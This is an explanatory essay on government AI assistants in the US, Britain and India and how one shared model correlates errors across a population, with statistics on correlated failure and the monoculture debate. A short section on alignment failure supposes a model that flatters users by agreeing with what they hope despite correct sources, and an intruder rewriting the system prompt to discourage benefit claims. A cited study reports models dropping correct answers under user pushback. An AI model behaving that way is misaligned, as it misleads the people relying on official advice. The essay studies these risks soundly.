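# Oversight of a single AI model that advises a whole population through government channels

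## Government assistants and the people they serve

A government assistant is a program that answers the public's questions about benefits, taxes, permits or farming in ordinary language, through a public body's website, app or telephone line. Current assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a given text. Between 2023 and 2026, the governments of India, Britain and the United States each introduced assistants to provide official information that people previously had to look up across thousands of web pages or get from an official.

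Each answer depends on two organisations, an operator and a supplier. The operator is the public body that runs the assistant and sets its instructions and sources. The supplier is the company that trains the model and provides it to the operator. If an official channel puts the assistant where people go first, it becomes their default adviser. The United States is plainly aiming for this. Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the administration wants its new site, America.gov, to be the main portal for federal services.

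Commercial chatbots also make mistakes, but their users chose them, can switch to another, and do not take their answers as the government's official position. The question to settle is whether a fault in a population's default adviser differs from the same fault in a commercial product only in how many people it affects.

### How a question becomes an answer

Suppose a parent in Britain asks the assistant whether they can still get child benefit after their partner's pay rise. The correct answer is that a high income in the household does not end the right to claim, but a tax charge takes back some or all of the money.

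A filter called a guardrail checks the question first. It may be a list of rules or a small separate model. It blocks abuse and subjects the operator has ruled out, and it can remove personal details. Britain's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, has a filter that removes personal details, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the launch announcement from the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK. If the parent has pasted in a National Insurance number, the filter should remove it.

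The next step is retrieval, in which the system finds relevant passages in a stored collection of documents, called the source index, and gives them to the model to answer from. In a common design, software cuts every document into short passages and computes a list of numbers to represent the meaning of each one. It also computes a list for the question, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. GOV.UK holds about 80,000 pages of guidance, and the parent needs passages from at least two of them, one on child benefit and one on the tax charge. If the search returns only the child benefit page, the model's answer can mislead the parent even if it reproduces that page accurately.

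The operator's software then assembles one long text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. These might require the model to use only the retrieved passages, to write plainly, and to refrain from recommending what the family should do. The passages, the earlier messages in the conversation and the question follow. Earlier messages on a different subject can make answers less accurate, so *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guide for users, recommends clearing the chat before changing subject.

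The model uses this text to generate a draft, a fragment of a word at a time. A final guardrail then checks the draft, for instance by comparing it with the passages or searching it for forbidden content. The guardrail either releases the draft or replaces it with a stock refusal. The parent sees a few sentences and some links.

A spoken service needs more steps than a text-only one. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR, a farm assistant in the Indian state of Maharashtra. It takes a spoken or typed question, translates it if necessary, searches information from research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer for the farmer's village or district, along with the source. A misheard crop name would make both the search and the answer wrong.

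Control over these parts is divided, and unevenly.

| Part | Who controls it | What a fault there could do to the parent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on the question | Operator | Turns away a legitimate question |
| Source index | Operator selects the pages; departments write them | Supplies last year's income threshold |
| Retrieval | Operator, often with a purchased search tool | Misses the page on the tax charge |
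| System prompt | Operator | Makes the model leave out something the family needs |
| Model | Supplier trains it; operator chooses which to use | Misreads a passage or invents a rule |
| Guardrail on the answer | Operator, often with a supplier's model | Releases a wrong answer or blocks a right one |

The operator controls most parts of the system and can correct a page or an instruction the same day. It has much less control over the model. It can choose a different model or write instructions to work around a recurring fault, but it did not train the model and usually cannot inspect what the training produced. The supplier may not know what a given department's index contains. A wrong answer can therefore result from a combination of the model and the operator's material that neither the operator nor the supplier tested.

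Outsiders have even less information. GDS's announcement and the user guide disclose GOV.UK Chat's sources and model but not its system prompt. When the assistant declines to answer, the refusal could come from either guardrail, the system prompt or the supplier's training, and it would look the same on screen in each case.

### The main deployments

The White House opened America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, the National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration, which provides buildings, purchasing and technology to the rest of the federal government, operates it. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, calls Google the "technology partner", but Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, says the site uses both Google's Gemini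 and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The site does not prominently identify either model.

The clearest American case of a single official adviser uses two models, and people who ask it the same question can get different responses. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) found that the site answered some users who asked who won the 2020 election and refused to answer others.

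America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources and requires no account. People can type, speak in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. For now it only provides information, but its operators promise that people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that the president also signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. If agencies comply, the order will make America.gov the default for those services, regardless of what people think of its answers.

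Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) opened GOV.UK Chat to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and announced it on 14 May. The assistant runs on the same model as Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and uses only GOV.UK guidance. It is available only in the app, but the same guidance is still on the GOV.UK website. GDS had tested it for a couple of years before the launch, including security checks with the government's AI Security Institute. Early demand was strongest on tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where a wrong answer can cost somebody money.

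India started earlier and has several overlapping services. Kisan e-Mitra, a voice-enabled chatbot launched in 2023, answers farmers' questions about government schemes, including income support, farm credit and crop insurance. It works in 11 regional languages, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a briefing from PIB, the government's press office.

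Bharat-VISTAAR, which the agriculture minister launched in February 2026, has a wider remit, covering crops, weather, pests, soil, market prices and ten central schemes. Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* (2026) lists an app, a chatbot, a web portal and a telephone number, 155261, through which farmers without smartphones can speak to the assistant. ICAR (2026), the state farm research council whose crop recommendations the service uses, also stressed access by ordinary phone call. Callers cannot click through to the source, so the people with the least access to alternatives lack the check that GOV.UK Chat relies on.

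Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, describes the Bharat-VISTAAR platform as federated, meaning that state and central databases stay where they are and exchange data through common standards. This spreads control over the data more than control over the answers, because farmers still get those answers through the platform's own chatbot, "Bharti". Tech Observer's report names the sources of the data but not the supplier of the model, so a farmer's representative could not learn from it who trained the model that gives the advice.

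### Potential reach and actual use

Governments often describe these services by the number of people who could use them, but wherever anyone has counted actual users, the number is much smaller.

In its first seven weeks, GOV.UK Chat had a little over 7,800 users, who asked about 15,000 questions, or roughly 300 a day and two per person. These figures predate the public announcement, so they say little about future use, but they are far below what a service used by a whole population would have. For America.gov, the available figure is an upper limit of more than 160 million people a month, the number who visit US government websites according to FedTech (2026), a trade magazine for federal technology staff. Those visits came before the assistant existed, so they don't show how many people will use it.

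The widest gap between claimed and documented reach is in India. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), a page from the government policy institute NITI Aayog, lists "140M+ farmers connected" as an impact metric. But it puts the number of land-owning farmers in the country at 110 million and gives no count of callers or questions. The Tribune's report on the launch presented 140 million as the number of farmers the government aims to empower. This is more believable, because the personal advice NITI Aayog describes depends on land records, and by late November 2025 the government had issued only 76 million of the farmer IDs that link people to those records.

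Limited language support further reduces the reach. The plan at launch was to add four languages to Hindi and English within three months. At the end of June, more than four months after launch, NITI Aayog still listed only Hindi and English. Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu daily, reported that when the state of Telangana signed an agreement to join in November, the Telugu chatbot and voice service were still to come.

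The published usage figures for Kisan e-Mitra are inconsistent. The government says the chatbot receives over 8,000 questions a day, and it put the total at over 9.2 million in April 2025 and over 9.3 million in December. At 8,000 a day, the total should have risen by about two million between those months. It rose by about 100,000, or roughly 400 a day, and even the largest allowance for rounding leaves the rate below 1,000 a day.

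The average since launch points the other way, to at least 8,500 questions a day. Use may have been heavy early on and then fallen steeply, or somebody may have changed the method of counting or kept repeating an old number. A separate report by Tech Observer gives a total of over 9.5 million, again with "more than 8,000" a day, which does not resolve the discrepancy. Anyone estimating how many farmers a fault in Kisan e-Mitra would affect could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

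Registrations and downloads are poor measures of use. Kisan Sarathi, an older Indian service that connects farmers with human experts, has 29.5 million registered farmers and has handled 1.92 million queries since July 2021, or about one for every fifteen farmers registered, according to Prokerala's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). Nearly all of them registered at a local farm science centre, and many may never have thought of themselves as users. For MahaVISTAAR, Pawar (2026), in *AI Farmer*, reported one million downloads in mid-June 2026, and the World Bank's figure at the end of August was more than three million. Downloads may have tripled in those ten weeks, but neither figure measures how many farmers asked a question.

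Of these programmes, the one with the largest demonstrated audience sent only one-way messages. Before the 2025 summer sowing season, the Indian government texted 38.8 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive locally. The system blended weather models with 125 years of rainfall records and could not take questions. Still, the programme shows that a government can deliver one AI system's output to tens of millions of people within a season.

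No single model yet advises hundreds of millions of people through an official channel, according to figures that the American, British and Indian governments have released. The case for special oversight is that these services are heading toward that scale and the channels are already in place.

### Mistakes, misaligned aims and decisions

If the assistant wrongly tells the parent that the pay rise has ended the family's right to child benefit, the error could have several different causes. The index may hold an obsolete page, retrieval may have missed the relevant one, or the model may have filled a gap with an invented rule, which the GOV.UK guide calls hallucination. All of these are mistakes, because the system was doing the job everyone wanted done but lacked knowledge or handled it badly.

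An alignment failure occurs when a system pursues something other than what its users or its legitimate operator want. Training that rewards pleasing answers might produce a model that agrees with whatever the parent seems to hope, even when it has been given the correct passage. An intruder who altered the system prompt could make the assistant discourage claims. The operator itself might also prefer fewer claims while the parent wants the money, in which case the assistant could not serve both.

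An operator can roughly tell whether an error comes from a missing fact or a wrong objective by supplying the right passage and asking again. If a fact was missing, the error should disappear. If the system has the wrong objective, the error should persist and lean the same way across many different questions. The test can mislead, because a model can misread a passage, and an obsolete threshold will also push every affected answer in one direction. The distinction matters for repair because an operator can replace a page but cannot retrain a supplier's model.

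Advice also differs from a decision. The tax authority decides whether to pay child benefit, while the assistant only affects whether a parent applies. If the authority refuses a claim, the parent gets a dated letter and a right of appeal. A parent who gives up after a discouraging answer from a chatbot gets neither, and never appears in any file of refused claims. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", and America.gov told Scribner, in response to one of its own suggested questions, that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice. These are sensible limits on the operator's responsibility, but when a parent asks "can we still get it?" and reads "no", that answer affects the family's income just as advice would.

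Assistants will move closer to making decisions as they begin to handle transactions. America.gov is due to start doing this in 2027, and the World Bank says the next step for MahaVISTAAR is to help with forms for direct benefit payments. If an assistant enters the wrong income on a form, the error becomes part of the record that an official or another program uses to make a decision.

### The argument for special oversight

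The case for holding these systems to a stricter standard than other software, or than other chatbots, rests on five premises.

1. One error reaches many people at once. Everyone with the same question draws on the same index, instructions and model, so a bad change affects all of them from the moment it goes live.
2. People rely on official answers. After the monsoon messages, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers surveyed in two Indian states reported changing their planting decisions. That is evidence about a weather forecast, and reliance on a chatbot could be higher or lower.
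3. Few can go elsewhere. This varies a great deal. The British parent can still open the GOV.UK website, while a farmer with a basic phone and no adviser nearby may have only the number to call.
4. Errors are found late. A parent who wrongly gives up a child benefit claim may also lose credits towards the state pension, and could discover it decades afterwards.
5. Withdrawal is hard. GDS could switch off GOV.UK Chat today and leave the public roughly where it was in 2025. A government that has moved its forms into an assistant and closed the counters has no such option.

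The argument is strongest when all five premises hold for the same service, because each matters less without the others. An error that reaches a million people does little damage if the operator notices within the hour and can restore the previous day's version, and ordinary software testing would then be enough. Slow discovery matters less when people routinely compare the answer with another source. All five premises have to be shown to hold for each service separately, since a premise that is true of a farm helpline in Telangana may be false of an app in Britain.

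## How a shared model correlates its users' errors

Suppose a million people ask an assistant the same question, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, 10,000 of them will get a wrong answer. The average would be the same if each person asked a separate adviser who erred 1 per cent of the time. The two arrangements differ in how far the actual number can stray from 10,000, which depends on correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to affect many users together because they share a cause.

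### Measuring correlated error

Let n be the number of people who ask, p the probability that any one of them gets a wrong answer, and r the correlation between two people's errors. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, they are always right or wrong together. For any two users, the probability that both get a wrong answer is

p² + r·p(1−p)

If p is 1 per cent, both people get a wrong answer in one pair in 10,000 when r is 0, and in about 11 pairs in 10,000 when r is 0.1. When r is 0.1, someone whose neighbour got a wrong answer has an 11 per cent chance of having got one too, rather than 1 per cent.

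The variance of the total number misled, which is its average squared distance from the expected number np, is

np(1−p)[1+(n−1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance if errors were independent, with each person contributing p(1−p). The bracket multiplies that variance to account for shared error. Each person's error can coincide with those of n−1 others, and r measures how strongly they do. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a deviation in number of people.

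| Correlation r | Expected number misled, of one million | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent advisers) | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 |
| 1 (identical answers) | 10,000 | about 99,500 |

If a million people each have a 1 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, the expected number misled is 10,000, but the likely range depends on r, the correlation between any two people's errors. With independent advisers, r is 0 and the number misled would almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. At r = 1, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three times the expected number, so most cases must mislead relatively few people and a few must mislead a great many. For example, r is about 0.1 if a fault misleads 110,000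 people in one case out of eleven and nobody in the other ten.

The second row matters most for a national service. A correlation of one in ten thousand is far too small to show up in ordinary testing, yet with a million users it makes the standard deviation of the share of people misled ten times larger than it would be if errors were independent. Independent errors average out as the audience grows, so the share settles close to p, but when errors have correlation r, its standard deviation never falls below √(r·p(1−p)), however many people ask.

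An operator knows in advance that about 1 per cent of the system's answers are wrong, but not which ones. Everyone who asks a question that the system gets wrong is exposed to the same fault.

### Why users of one model get different answers

A language model lies between the two extremes. Software usually picks each fragment of an answer partly at random, so two people who type the same words can get different replies. Differences in wording matter more. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two effects on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6 per cent of cases when asked the same wording twice, and in 17.2 per cent when asked two equivalent wordings. Wording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

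Such figures give a rough value for r, because the probability that exactly one of two users gets a wrong answer is 2p(1−p)(1−r). For example, if the model erred on 30 per cent of the questions, 17.2 per cent disagreement would put r at about 0.6. So even when a model is quite sensitive to wording, its users' errors can be much more strongly correlated than the r = 0.1 in the table.

Averages hide this variation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put paraphrased questions from four tests to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed modestly, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent. An operator who tracked only the average would see steady performance even if two neighbours who worded the same question differently got opposite answers.

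Larger commercial models may come closer to the extreme in which all users receive the same errors. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models gave highly consistent answers to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, though less so for some phrasings than others. The researchers asked each question 30 times in the original wording and in five rephrased forms. They did not measure whether the answers were right. If an answer is wrong, consistency makes it worse for a population because more people receive the same error.

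*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across phrasings. On a medical test, Llama3-8B gave different answers as the prompt varied, while Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer every time. Users who compared answers from Llama3-8B would discover that something was wrong, but users of Llama3-8B-Instruct would take their agreement as confirmation that the answer was right.

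Users who share a language can also share a model's errors. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that 30 models answered the same factual questions unevenly across six languages, and that the problem was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Retrieval can widen these differences. Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested eight models in five languages on questions for which the Wikipedia editions in two languages differed. When only one edition contained a fact, the models generally used it, but when the editions contradicted each other, the answers strongly followed the one in the user's language. An Indian farm service with an outdated Hindi page and a correct English one could therefore give its Hindi speakers the same wrong answer while answering other users correctly.

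Models differ in how much their answers change with the language used. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9 per cent of Swiss ballot questions, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on only 50 per cent. These questions are matters of opinion rather than fact.

Earlier messages in a chat also make the model's answers differ between users. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested what happened when a user replied to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up the correct answer in 4.7 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 19.4 per cent and the small Mistral 7B in 62.2 per cent. This tendency can also make users' errors more correlated. If thousands of parents mention the same rumour about child benefit, they all push the model towards the same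 mistake.

### Where a shared error starts

A fault that many users share can start in the model, the source index or the system prompt, and each leaves a different pattern.

A fault in the model appears even when retrieval has supplied the right page, and it appears in every other service that runs on the same version, including other governments' services. It can begin or end on the day an operator changes version. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, lists a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for sorting questions, writing answers and checking their quality. If that model misread a rule when writing an answer, it might well misread it again when checking.

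*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly a model's errors can be spread. It tested 11 models on questions about British government services, without giving them the GOV.UK pages, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its facts matched a reference answer. (Another model generated the references from GOV.UK text, so some mismatches may come from errors in the references.) On a sample of 500 questions, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81. Most answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor, so the errors mainly affect people with certain questions, and probably the same people each time.

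A fault in the source index produces the same error, often the same wrong figure, for everyone whose question leads to the bad page. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a case from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. A Google AI overview put the cost of setting up a charity at £13 online or £40 by post, when the fee had risen to £100 or £124. The main government page on registering a company was correct, but the overview drew on an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned the word "charity".

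The department's first audit found 150 pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views over the same period. Errors on such pages had done little harm because almost nobody read them. Automated search can make one of these pages the source for everybody who asks a narrow question. Checking the link does not protect users, because it leads to the page with the error. In GOV.UK Chat, the publishing system sends each new or changed page to the index, which held roughly 700,000 passages in October 2025. One editor's mistake can therefore reach users quickly, though the correction can too.

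A fault in the system prompt affects answers on many subjects at once. If an operator tells the model to keep answers very short, it may drop the exceptions from answers on tax, driving licences and benefits. The British test gives some idea of the effect of changing a prompt, which can help one model and harm another. When Majithia and colleagues placed the same three sample exchanges before every question, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and its refusals roughly doubled, to 1.6 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-32B rose from 0.83 to 0.86.

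Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a related effect when testing whether a model's errors on different questions are correlated. Ali detected no correlation when answers were drawn independently, but did when all the questions shared a set of examples or a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Text that precedes every question can therefore correlate a model's errors on unrelated subjects.

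### What several suppliers would change

Buying models from different companies would keep one model's errors from reaching everyone, but only if the models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The rate was 60 per cent on Helm, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 per cent, and 42 per cent on the Hugging Face data, where guessing would give 13 per cent.

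Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A government that bought both could have wrongly assumed that their errors were independent.

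In a third dataset, 20 models rated 60 CVs against job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used these ratings to simulate employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also separately simulated a job market in which each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. When all employers in that market shared one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average. This result bears on a wider dispute over whether monoculture is harmful.

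Agreement on wrong answers is an imperfect measure of whether two models work alike inside. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, it depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are, and two unrelated models may both choose an attractive one. But whatever the reason for the agreement, someone who asks the second model for another opinion gets the same wrong answer.

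Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different developers, Google and Alibaba.

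Dividing N by the bracket in the variance formula gives the effective number of models, N/[1+(N−1)r], which is the number of fully independent models that would average out errors equally well. Nee and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.285 among seven models, which makes them equivalent to 2.58 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses a related method and puts the effective number for five models at about 1.6. At a correlation of 0.56, three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding more could never raise the effective number to 1.8.

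Voting among models doesn't necessarily help either. In the tests by Nee and colleagues, the most common answer among the seven models was right 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the best single model. For 99.8 per cent of the questions, at least one of the seven had the right answer, so the difficulty was in identifying it.

A government might instead divide the public among suppliers. If three suppliers each serve a third of a population of one million, and the error correlation is 0.9 between users of the same model and 0.56 between users of different models, the average correlation over all pairs falls from 0.9 to 0.67. With an error probability p of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the number of people given wrong advice falls from about 94,000 to 82,000. If the three models' errors were independent, it would fall to 54,000.

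Even this is optimistic, because it counts only faults in the model. America.gov uses models from two companies, but an error in one of its official source pages could mislead users of both. To make errors less correlated, a government would have to measure how often candidate models fail on the same questions about its services, and separately keep its source pages correct.

### Whether people take over a model's errors

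Correlated advice causes correlated harm only to the extent that people act on it. Suppose each user's answer is wrong with probability p, and the errors in any two users' answers have correlation r. If each user follows the advice with probability f, independently of the others, the correlation between their resulting mistakes is roughly f times r when p is small. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, if each of a million users follows the advice with probability 0.5, the standard deviation of the number who act on a wrong answer is about 15,700.

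Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this kind of transmission on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference.

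The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no reasoning. The figure is not comparable with the correlations above, which are based on whether answers were right or wrong.

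Spiro tested whether people had picked up the models' errors by comparing the crowd's forecasts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, with its forecasts from February 2023 onwards, on 179 questions that were open in both periods. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasters should when they get new information. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

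This is weak evidence that people resist a model's errors. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. The second forecast came soon after the launch, when probably few forecasters were used to asking a chatbot. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts. A farmer who rings a government helpline has less reason to overrule its advice, and the Indian monsoon forecasts did change many farmers' planting decisions.

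Spiro also compared the crowd's bias with the models' bias across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT the two correlated at 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned their biases from people, though five subject areas are too few to prove it. If it is true, a model's errors will often confirm what users already believe, and users will be more likely to act on them.

### Training models to fail separately

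Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that are each accurate and rarely all fail on the same person. They measure failure as the probability that all the models get a given case wrong.

Such joint failures have two sources. The training data may be unrepresentative for that case, and retraining on the same data will then hardly help. The fault may instead lie in the random choices made during training, which the seed determines, and retraining with a new seed may then get the case right. The method that Cohen and colleagues analyse works for the second kind of fault. It requires a "pointwise replicable" training procedure, which means that with the seed held fixed, two different samples of data lead to the same answer on any given case, except with a small probability ρ.

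Let q be the probability that a single training run gets the case wrong, and assume it is below one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a share 1−√ρ of possible training samples, the probability that all k models fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 5 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and three models, the bound is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. Three copies of one model would all fail together 5 per cent of the time. But replicability requires a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that for a small number of models, collecting more data and training each model on its own portion is more efficient.

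They also prove that if a small group of people is missing from the training sample, all k models may fail its members however the developer varies the seeds, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Only more data makes this less likely. For a public service, the group might be speakers of a minor language or growers of an uncommon crop, who may also have few other advisers.

The results apply to yes-or-no classification with a fixed correct answer, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a loan, and not to writing free text. Cohen and colleagues also discuss models that developers adapt from one pretrained model, which is how many products are made. The guarantee still holds if the adaptation meets the conditions on accuracy and replicability, but in general a blind spot in the shared base model can remain in every version. An operator that buys a finished model has no control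 over how it was trained or adapted, and would have to ask its supplier to train differently.

The measure of success counts a case as a failure only if every model gets it wrong. This makes sense for someone who applies to several banks and needs one to say yes. It suits advice less well, because a parent who asked three assistants about child benefit and got two wrong answers and one right one would still have to work out which to believe.

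## Whether one shared adviser is worse than many

Monoculture means that all decisions or advice of one kind come from the same model, as when a population gets its official advice from one assistant. The word comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Researchers disagree about whether monoculture in software does comparable harm. Most of them have studied hiring, so their conclusions apply to public advice only where it works the same way as hiring.

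### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that hiring can get worse as more firms use the same program to rank job applicants, even if the program ranks them more accurately than a firm's own recruiters do.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a program that gives both firms the same ranking.

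Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a recruiter and by 2.2 for the program, so the program is more accurate.

| | Two separate recruiters | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 60.2% |
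| Chance that neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Average combined value of the two hires (at most 5) | 4.483 | 4.478 |

If two firms use the same program to rank candidates and it ranks the best one last, neither firm hires that person. If each firm uses its own recruiter and one makes that mistake, the other may still pick the candidate. Yet whatever the other firm does, each firm gets a better hire on average by using the program. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

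The loss in this example is about 0.1 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which it is about 4 per cent, and another, with three firms, in which the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the harm is possible, but not that it is common or large.

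The effect also depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. Parents asking about child benefit don't compete, because one parent's answer doesn't affect another's. If a shared assistant is more accurate for each parent, it misleads fewer parents on average. The effect could return where people's choices affect one another, for example if many farmers plant the crop that one assistant recommends.

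### Failing the same people everywhere

Another objection is that a shared adviser can be unfair to individuals. An applicant whom one firm rejects for a silly reason can try the next firm, but if all the firms use the same software, they will all reject the applicant for the same reason. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that this "systemic exclusion" is unfair even when the software is highly accurate overall.

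Human recruiters are biased too, but the bias varies between firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faced bias at one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere.

Bommasani and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants, and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly refuse 1 per cent. If both wrongly refuse 5 per cent, the measure is 5. In tests on three datasets, models consistently failed the same people more often when they shared training data. Results were mixed for models that shared a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular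 tasks, and depended heavily on the method of adaptation.

With only one decision-maker, the measure is always 1, because failing someone everywhere is the same as failing them once. When a single assistant covers a single subject, systemic exclusion is therefore ordinary error, with no second chance to get a correct answer. The objection is stronger when a government uses the same model for many services. If the model misunderstands a dialect, people who speak it may get poor answers on tax, health and housing, while each department sees an acceptable average for its own service.

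Jain and colleagues judge the severity of a "bottleneck" by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. GOV.UK Chat is a mild bottleneck because anyone can still read the GOV.UK pages. America.gov would become a severe one if its assistant were the only way to renew a document.

### The defence of monoculture

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 proof, has since argued that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though the choice may affect which ten. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

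Many separate algorithms don't necessarily protect minorities either. Members of a group can go without jobs even if ninety algorithms don't all rank the group at the bottom. For example, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can miss out if each firm hires a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome follows from one ranking. With many algorithms, the result also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

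They also argue that a single system can combine many models. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's value. A shared ranking based on the average of all the estimates picked the best candidates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst.

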